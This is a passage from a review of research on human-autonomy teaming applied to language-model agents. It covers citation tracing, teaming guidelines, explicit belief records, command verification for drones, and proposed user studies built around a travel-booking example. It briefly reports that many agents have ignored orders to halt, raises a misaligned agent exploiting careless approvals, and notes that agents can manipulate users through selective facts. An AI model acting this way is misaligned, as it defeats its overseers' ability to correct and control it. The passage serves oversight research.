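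| Shared mental model | With changes | Teach users the agent's limits and regular failures, and announce what each update changes |
| Operator training | With changes | Put short warnings where they apply, and reserve courses for people who supervise agents as a job |
| Predicting the agent's exact steps | No | Make the range of possible outcomes predictable instead |
| Carrying trust over from one version to the next | No | Test the new version repeatedly before restoring its permissions |
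| Relying on repeated work alone to correct misunderstandings | No, until long-term studies support it | Compare the user's expectations with the agent's behavior at intervals |

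## Which ideas were credited and which were reinvented

Several ideas that apply to language-model agents, such as letting a person interrupt the machine, appear in agent papers that never mention human-autonomy teaming. The researchers may have developed them independently or picked them up from a field in between. Knowing an idea's source helps a designer find earlier experiments on it, including the ones that went badly.

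### How to trace an idea

The clearest sign that a paper inherited an idea is a citation to the older work for that idea. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. He and colleagues, who tested whether people benefit from editing an agent's plan, call the two errors people make with a machine's advice "misuse" and "disuse". The human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley made these terms standard in 1997, but He and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on AI advice for them, so the terms had passed through at least one other field. The word "team" can even be misleading, since much research on "human-AI teams" studies people who take advice from a classifier and owes little to NASA's program.

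Sometimes the older and newer work share an author. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software can take the lead. He later co-wrote *Navigating Rifts* with Shaikh and colleagues, which cites those principles when it argues that both people and models should work to detect misunderstandings. The paper also credits a system that Horvitz and Tim Paek described in 2007, which predicted when a caller's conversation with a computer was likely to go wrong and transferred the caller early to a human operator. Shaikh and colleagues similarly trained a model to predict trouble from a user's first message.

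An idea can also lose its attribution when it passes through another field. Feng and colleagues take their definition of autonomy from robotics and credit "Levels of AGI" for part of their focus on the user. Researchers in human-robot interaction have long used versions of Sheridan's 1978 levels of automation. The five user roles that Feng and colleagues propose may therefore descend from those levels, even though their paper cites neither Sheridan nor Parasuraman.

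A missing citation doesn't show that authors were unaware of an older work or copied it. They may have left it out to save space or because they considered it too far from their problem. A listed work doesn't always play a part in the argument, either. Zhai and colleagues list three classics on how people and software share control, including Horvitz's principles, but don't appear to cite any of them in the text.

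### A check of six reference lists

The table shows the results of a small check, done in early December 2026, of six papers about agents that people plan with, supervise or interrupt. The check involved reading each paper's reference list entry by entry, sorting the older works by field, and looking up what the text cites the most relevant ones for. It covered five of the lists in full, but the list in *Navigating Rifts* only from A to the first entry for Schegloff.

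| Paper | Teaming program | Older research on automation and control | Human-computer interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, on interruptions | None | None | None |
| Zhai and colleagues, on undoing work | None | None | Listed, but apparently not cited in the text |
| Mozannar and colleagues, on Magentic-UI | None | Adjustable autonomy (2001) | Yes |
| He and colleagues, on editing plans | None | Trust in automation (1992 to 2004) | Yes |
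| Feng and colleagues, on levels of autonomy | None | None, apart from robotics | Yes |
| Shaikh and colleagues, on common ground | None found | None found | Yes, along with linguistics |

None of the lists includes work from the teaming program, but most include research on human-computer interaction. This is consistent with ideas having passed through an intermediate field, but it can't show which route any particular idea took.

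The sample is chosen, not representative. Lou and colleagues, for example, build openly on team situation awareness, and including their paper would have changed the result. Even if someone had drawn the five complete lists at random, they would say little about the field. If 45% of all agent papers cited the teaming program, the chance of finding no such citation in five would still be

$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

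*Magentic-UI* and *Navigating Rifts* share three authors (Hussein Mozannar, Gagan Bansal and Adam Fourney), so their rows aren't independent and partly reflect what one group of colleagues reads.

The same three researchers helped write *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, the list of twelve things that users and agents need to communicate. It isn't in the table because the check covered its discussion of earlier work but not its reference list. That discussion credits Clark and Brennan for common ground, and research on human teams for three mechanisms of good teamwork: shared mental models, mutual trust and closed-loop communication, in which the receiver of a message confirms it. Bansal and colleagues think some of these apply to teams of people and AI, but warn that people and machines understand and communicate differently.

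### What the papers used older work for

An agent paper is an uncredited match if it contains a teaming idea but cites no teaming research, whatever the reason. The benchmark for interruptions by Zou and colleagues is one example. Every work in its reference list dates from 2023 or later, and the studies it describes as "early work" on human-agent collaboration date from 2024 and 2025. In their account, researchers first let agents ask people for help and only later let people steer the agents, but Christoffersen and Woods were already asking for directable machines in 2002. Zou and colleagues claim only the first systematic study of interruptions for agents doing long tasks on websites, and nothing in the older literature contradicts that.

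Zhai and colleagues match a teaming idea without crediting it, but they carefully credit database research. They say that their classes of reversible and irreversible action mirror the saga, a method that database researchers published in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a step that compensates for it if a later one fails. Zhai and colleagues claim only that applying this classification to language-model agents is new. A developer who follows the citation will find decades of experience with canceling half-finished work, which may be more useful for an agent that books travel than anything in aviation.

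*Magentic-UI* shows why the purpose of a citation matters. Mozannar and colleagues cite the California research on adjustable autonomy in a list of works on building multi-agent systems. When they discuss when to interrupt a user, they compare their problem with "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning in which a classifier learns which cases to pass to a person. They point out that researchers in that field have a clear signal of when deferring was right, while designers of agents don't. Scerri and colleagues had studied a closer problem. Their formula wouldn't supply the missing data, but it identifies what to measure, such as how soon the person is likely to answer.

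He and colleagues got more from the older work they cite. They took the distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behavior, from research on trust in automation. So they asked participants whether they trusted a plan, and separately recorded the plan's quality and the outcome. They needed these separate measures to show that participants tended to trust the agent even when its plan was flawed.

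### Complaints from an older field

Three papers from 2025 argue that research on language-model agents repeats or neglects earlier work. All three are written from the perspective of multi-agent systems, the study of how autonomous programs interact.

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a fashionable name for what researchers already called intelligent agents, and that "multiagentic AI" is a new name for multi-agent systems. Botti wants developers to build on existing standards and methods, such as those for negotiation, trust and reputation among programs, rather than reinvent them.

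In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems built from several language models borrow terms from the older field of multi-agent systems but lack the properties those terms describe. They find gaps in four areas: the social side of agency, the design of the environment, coordination and communication, and the measurement of emergent behavior (patterns that arise from the agents' interaction). They warn that the new field could lose momentum by revisiting problems that earlier researchers have already addressed.

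*Agentifying Agentic AI*, by Dignum and Dignum (2025), focuses more on what the older field can contribute. It recommends explicit models of how agents reason, cooperate and follow rules, such as the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has committed to doing.

These complaints mostly concern how programs deal with one another, not how a pilot or an office manager supervises one, so they don't establish that agent developers have neglected human factors. But the belief-desire-intention architecture is relevant to transparency. A program that stores its current goal as a separate record can show the operator the goal it is actually using, whereas a language-model agent describes its goal in generated text that may be wrong. The travel agent's developer could borrow part of the older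 design by keeping the budget, dates and travelers' names in ordinary data fields. The harness could then display those fields to the manager and check every purchase against them.

### The case for starting again

Older methods often depended on a hand-built model of the job. Miller's planner needed a hierarchy of tasks for each mission, and the California assistants needed estimates of how people would respond. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier agents usually had simple models with structured inputs and outputs, while current ones take requests in ordinary language. They add that current agents can use a wide range of tools, and some can run any code they write. Nobody could draw up a complete task hierarchy for such an agent in advance, so Bansal and colleagues argue that researchers should revisit the older guidelines.

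Language models have removed some of the hand-building needed to undo work after a change of plan. A classical planner needs a formal description of each action to work out whether it conflicts with a new goal. Zhai and colleagues instead ask a language model whether the action still fits the request. But their method needs every tool to be labelled by whether its effects are reversible, and the tools in their tests came with those labels. To label the travel agent's tools, someone would still have to read the airline's fare rules.

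Zhai and colleagues also argue that their setting is new because their user changes the goal, whereas research on plan repair usually keeps the goal fixed while the world changes. That separates their work from plan repair but not from human factors, since in 2004 Klein and colleagues already wanted machines to negotiate goals.

Independent reinvention is also some evidence that an idea addresses a real problem. Suppose a research group has a 60% chance of proposing an idea if the problem is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Each independent proposal doubles the odds that the problem is real. Starting from even odds, one proposal raises the probability to 67% and a second raises it to 80%. If the second group got the idea from the first, the probability stays at 67%. Reference lists can't settle whether the second group worked independently, because the idea may have reached it through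 a product or a conversation.

The second proposal is also better evidence that the problem exists than that the solution works. Researchers keep returning to levels of autonomy, which suggests that developers need a way to describe how much an agent does alone. This doesn't show that levels predict how well people will perform, which Jamieson and Skraaning doubted.

### A level without its warning

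The approver level in Feng and colleagues' scale shows what can be overlooked when an idea is reintroduced without the evidence behind it. At this level, the agent does the whole job and contacts the user only for help or approval. The paper lists three open questions about it: how to prevent careless approvals, how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting them, and how the agent can recognize a consequential action. It doesn't address whether a user who has taken no part in the work will understand the problem when the agent contacts them.

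Human factors researchers had studied for decades how people take over from automation. Based on their experiments, the National Academies committee warned that people are least prepared to step in when an entire function is automated. An agent at the approver level creates those conditions and then leaves the person to handle its failures. Feng and colleagues ask how to make handoffs smooth, but for the collaborator level, where the user has been working alongside the agent and is better prepared.

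Suppose the travel agent buys four tickets for $2,600 with a company card that has a $6,000 limit. It reserves four rooms, and the hotel places a $2,640 hold on the card. The agent then finds a hotel closer to the conference at the same price and tries to reserve four rooms there. The bank declines the payment, so the agent asks the manager for another card.

A manager who had followed the work would know about the first hotel and cancel it. One who hadn't might enter a second card number, leaving the company with eight rooms for four people. The manager could approve the request but couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong.

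The older evidence doesn't prove that managers would make this mistake. Many of the experiments involved vehicles or control rooms, where people had to react quickly, while a manager can spend ten minutes reading a log. But a designer who knew the evidence would have the harness list all open bookings and holds whenever the agent asks for help. They would also test the request on managers who hadn't been watching the agent, and count how many found the first hotel before entering a second card.

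## Research that joins teaming and language-model agents

Some researchers deliberately apply research on teamwork to language-model agents. They have written guidelines and research agendas, built prototypes, and begun to put language models into laboratory teams. Few have tested whether people get better results with an agent designed this way.

### Guidelines from 25 experts

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) proposes 24 guidelines, arranged by the stages that psychologists use to describe human teams, from forming the team to finishing a job. Each guideline addresses the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the organization.

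The researchers began with a workshop for 15 experts on human-AI teaming. The experts watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that performs tasks on websites, and imagined building a version that was better at teamwork. They wanted the agent to consult the user when it was unsure and not to make payments or modify files by itself. They also thought that older guidelines concentrated on the AI and neglected the people around it.

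Next, the researchers reviewed 93 empirical papers on people working with language models and extracted 481 recommendations, many of them overlapping. When a paper made no recommendation, they derived one from its findings. They combined these with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts then read about a person and an agent having problems, and used the guidelines to think of ways to prevent them. After the experts commented, the researchers merged overlapping guidelines, leaving 24.

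Nine of the guidelines concern shared awareness, coordination and correction. The examples from the travel booking are invented.

| Purpose | Guideline, in brief | In the travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared awareness | Tell your teammate what you can and can't do | The agent mentions that it can't phone the hotel |
| | Adapt to the person | It explains fare types to a manager who rarely books flights |
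| | Provide training in AI | The company teaches managers to state their limits |
| | Customize the agent for the task | The designer has it read the refund terms before each purchase |
| Task coordination | Communicate directly, with a focus on action | "Approve Lee's $650 ticket by 5 p.m.?" |
| | Match the agent's initiative to how the team works | It suggests other hotels only if the manager welcomes that |
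| | Share the initiative on tasks that affect each other | It asks the manager to call about a group rate while it books flights |
| Monitoring and correction | Keep the team aware of the work in progress | It shows who already has a ticket |
| | Correct an agent that strays from the team's goals | The manager stops it from booking for Dana |

A designer can put the guidelines for the agent in its standing instructions, but this works only if the model can follow them, as Yurrita and colleagues assume. That is a large assumption for course correction, since many agents have ignored orders to halt. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest borrowing controls from multi-agent systems, such as software guards that enforce a team's rules from outside the model.

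Experts can judge whether a guideline is clear and helps them think of useful precautions, and they can spot side effects. Some warned that explanations might make people rely on an agent too much, so Yurrita and colleagues changed "explanations" to "information" in the guideline on checking an agent's output. But experts can't show by discussion that agents designed this way waste less money or cause fewer accidents. To test that, researchers would have to give the guidelines to some designers and not others, then have people use the resulting agents.

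The experts also disagreed about where the guidelines apply. They found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal assistants, but several groups of guidelines seemed irrelevant to a travel assistant. One expert asked, "Who is the team here?" The researchers conclude that the guidelines suit workplaces better than consumer services, where people may use an agent only once. That conclusion rests on very few opinions, because each of the 25 experts considered only one scenario. All of them worked at academic institutions. The office manager's booking falls between the two settings, since it is a travel purchase but also a recurring job done for colleagues.

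### A record of what the partner wants

Yurrita and colleagues presented their guidelines at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for the same community in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. They warn that an agent can converse fluently without sharing the user's understanding of the job. They describe five challenges and propose older methods that researchers could adapt for each.

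| Challenge | Example of the difficulty | Older method to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Telling a lasting preference from a temporary constraint | Goal recognition, which infers aims from actions |
| Managing authority and commitments | Deciding when to act, ask, wait or hand over | Adjustable autonomy |
| Handling disagreement | A dispute over facts calls for inquiry, but a conflict of interests may call for negotiation | Formal argumentation, which tracks claims and objections to them |
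| Preventing manipulation | An agent can steer a decision by choosing which true facts to mention | Models of trust that separate competence from willingness to cooperate |
| Learning in both directions | The job gets done, but the person understands it no better | Tutoring systems that model what the learner knows |

Mirsky and colleagues propose helping agents understand people by pairing a language model with an explicit record of beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments. The model would read messages and suggest entries. Separate software would keep the record, along with the evidence for each entry, how certain it is and how it has changed. The agent would then base its decisions on the record instead of working out what the person wants each time.

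For the travel booking, part of such a record might look like this:

| Entry | Kind | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is attending | Belief about the trip | The original request | Withdrawn after Dana's email |
| The manager prefers direct flights | Guess about the manager | Chose one last year, when the agent showed no others | Weak, so ask |
| Spend no more than $6,000 | Goal | The manager's message | Confirmed |
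| The manager will phone the hotel | Commitment | The manager's reply this morning | Open |

Unlike a simple list of dates and prices, the record includes the evidence behind the entry about direct flights, so the manager or the software can see that the agent's own filtering produced the apparent preference. The open commitment would also stop the agent from booking rooms while the manager is on the phone.

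Language models could reduce the manual work that such records used to require, but they could also introduce mistakes. If the model misreads an email, the software will store the wrong belief. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees can fail when language is misinterpreted. A mistake in a visible record should be easier to correct than one inside the model, but someone still has to notice it.

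They report no new experiments. They blame recent security incidents partly on language-model researchers' neglect of older work, but they don't show that the older methods would have prevented any of those incidents.

In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2026), Zou, Huang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the benchmark for interruptions, survey existing systems. They classify each system by its environment and participants, the feedback people give, the type of interaction, the order and timing of the work, and how information flows. In 54 of the 61 papers they counted, people and agents communicated by conversation, and in 55 they took turns. They suggest that turn-taking suits people's cognitive limits, but it is also easier to program, and we can't tell from the counts which reason matters more.

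The survey and the AAMAS chapter both call for two-way learning between people and agents, and warn against relying on simulated people. Zou and colleagues add that researchers usually measure the agent's accuracy but not the time and effort people spend working with it. Yet they call people who give little feedback "lazy users", when some of them may have too much to review.

Zou and colleagues emphasize making the model itself a better collaborator through prompting, training on examples of human feedback, and reinforcement learning. Mirsky and colleagues want to keep some of the agent's knowledge outside the model, where a person can inspect and correct it. A developer could do both, but only keeping knowledge outside the model lets the manager delete a mistaken preference before the next trip.

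### Checking a command before a drone flies

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether a vehicle can carry out a command before the vehicle moves. Miller's planner for combat aircraft could already report that a mission was impossible, but this system accepts commands in ordinary English and identifies which part of the command is the problem.

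It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the operator's command into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when.
2. A filter splits the translation into simpler conditions.
3. For each condition, the filter calculates the set of starting positions and speeds from which the vehicle could meet it, given how the vehicle moves.
4. If the vehicle's current state is in every set, a planner computes a route. Otherwise, the language model receives the failed conditions and explains the problem to the operator.

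For example, a command to reach a goal area $g_1$ within 30 seconds without ever touching an obstacle $O_1$ becomes

$$\Diamond_{[0,30]}\, g_1 \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,30]}\, \neg O_1$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "at some point in this period", $\Box$ means "throughout this period", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". If $R_i$ is the set of starting states from which the vehicle can meet condition $i$, the filter accepts a command with $p$ conditions when the current state $x_0$ satisfies

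$$x_0 \in R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_p$$

Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this test can miss conflicts between conditions. The vehicle may be able to meet each condition separately but have no single route that meets them all. The planner should then fail to find a route, but the operator wouldn't learn which conditions conflict. Checking a budget one trip at a time has the same problem. With $5,000 to spend, each traveler's $1,310 trip is affordable, but all four cost $5,240.

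Splitting a command can also make it stricter. "Don't enter this area until you have reached the goal" becomes "never enter this area, and reach the goal". The filter could therefore reject a mission that is possible.

In one test, a simulated school bus had to reach three stops between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m., but a school zone closed until 9:00 blocked the way to one of them. When asked whether the mission was possible, GPT-4o answered yes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave uncertain or conditional answers. The filter correctly rejected the mission whichever model's translation it used.

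Two of those translations also contained mistakes unrelated to the closed school zone. GPT-4o's made the bus avoid a construction zone that would not close until the next day, and Llama 4's required a fixed order of stops when any order would do. The filter checks only whether the vehicle can carry out the translation, not whether it matches what the operator meant. Translating the logic back into English and showing it to the operator before the flight would help catch such mistakes.

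In another test, a small drone completed a 30-second mission after the filter approved it. The researchers then edited the logic by hand to require the drone to be in two distant places at once. The filter found the exact condition at fault, and the language model suggested visiting the two places separately. Splitting the original command had cut planning time from 286 seconds to 41, which is still longer than the flight, so the system may be too slow for changes during flight. No outside operators took part, so the tests don't show whether people would understand the feedback or give better commands because of it.

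### Correcting each other's picture of the world

A feasible command can still fail if the person and the machine have different mental models. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for them to correct each other. The method allows for either side to lack information, whereas earlier methods usually assumed that one side was right. A conversation begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't predict. A language model identifies which side is missing a fact, and the robot updates its own record or tells the person. The person then repeats the point back to confirm it.

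Moorman and colleagues planned to test this but report no results. In their planned study, a person and a robot would host a dinner party together, and the researchers would count the facts the two still disagreed about after each exchange.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. When a user asks, for example, why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, the system checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether it can see one now, and whether something else has to happen first. If the robot says that the microwave is closed, the user can answer, "But the microwave is open!", and the system corrects its record.

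The researchers tested the system's explanations and recovery suggestions on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. The system was right every time when explaining why the robot had not located an object, 79% of the time when explaining unmet conditions, and 78% of the time when suggesting how to recover. Some failures came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a short glossary raised accuracy on unmet conditions from 79% to 92%.

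The same language model did much worse when it had the camera image but not the robot's records. This is some of the best evidence here for keeping the kind of explicit record that Mirsky and colleagues propose, although the test was small. The scores average ratings from one of the researchers and from the language model that wrote the answers, so neither rater was independent.

Besch and colleagues left a user study for later. It should test, among other things, what happens when the user is wrong, since the system can overwrite the robot's belief with the user's correction. It would make sense for the travel agent to accept the manager's word on who is attending but check a claim about free cancellation against the hotel's confirmation.

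### Language models in teaming laboratories

In older teaming experiments, a hidden person often played the machine, a method called "Wizard of Oz". SONIC, a research group at Northwestern University, has designed an experiment that replaces this person with a language model in a group chat. The researchers plan to vary the task and the AI teammate's functions, then compare the teams' performance and social interactions. *The AI Collaborator* (2024) describes a similar tool, built on GPT-4, that lets researchers set the AI teammate's personality anywhere from dominant to cooperative.

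Using a language model instead of a hidden person who can follow a script makes these experiments more realistic but harder to control, because the model may respond differently to each team. Researchers will need more teams to separate the effect of a design from this variation.

Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta, at Clemson University, had 778 people work online with a commercial language model on a task that required them to depend on each other. They told some participants that the model was a tool and others that it was a teammate. Those who were told it was a teammate trusted it more and spoke to it more positively. Participants' earlier experience with AI also predicted how they saw the model.

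Flathmann and colleagues conclude that calling a capable AI a teammate can improve people's perceptions and interactions. That may help people who would otherwise reject good advice. But a label doesn't make a model more reliable, so some of the added trust could be misplaced. Shneiderman's objection to the word "team" was partly about this risk. To test for misplaced trust, researchers would have to plant errors and see whether people catch fewer of them when the model is called a "teammate".

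*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) addresses a different problem, the lack of common questionnaires. Two new questionnaires measure how cooperative an AI seems and how much working with it feels like teamwork. To help validate them, researchers had 182 people check facts with four versions of a chatbot that differed in autonomy and in how well their goals matched the user's. The researchers acknowledge that a single exchange could have completed the task, so it involved much less dependence than a long job with an agent.

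### The experiment most needed

The people in these studies have mostly given opinions or worked with a model on short tasks:

| Kind of work | What people have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Ten experts judged their clarity and relevance | Whether following them improves results |
| Research agendas | No new tests | Whether explicit records prevent misunderstandings |
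| Built systems | Demonstrations by the researchers | Whether users understand the feedback and correct the right thing |
| Laboratory experiments | 778 people saw a tool or a teammate, and 182 checked facts | Whether people recover when a long job goes wrong |

Teaming researchers already know how to study recovery from disruptions. In experiments on space missions that Kargarnovin and colleagues review, resilient teams recovered faster by adapting how they coordinated and by matching their trust more closely to the machine's reliability. No experiment yet applies such measures to a language-model agent while changing only one teaming feature at a time.

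The explicit record of the agent's goals, beliefs and commitments is a good feature to start with, because researchers have proposed it in detail and part of it works on a robot. Three groups of office managers could book the same trip with the same model. The first group would have an ordinary chat window, and the second would also see the record but could correct it only by sending a message. The third could edit the record directly, and the harness would block any purchase that conflicted with it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether seeing the record helps, and comparing the last two would show whether direct, enforced control adds anything.

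Dana would withdraw partway through, and the researchers would count how many pairs then made a wrong purchase. Suppose 40% of pairs did so with the ordinary chat and 20% with a visible record. The study would need about 80 managers in each group, or 240 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Flathmann and colleagues recruited more than three times that many people.

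The managers should also book several more trips, because Lou and colleagues doubt that working with an agent repeatedly necessarily improves people's understanding of it. For one of the later trips, the record should contain a false entry, such as "The manager prefers direct flights". If managers with the editable record leave the entry there and miss the cheaper fares, they have control that they don't use.
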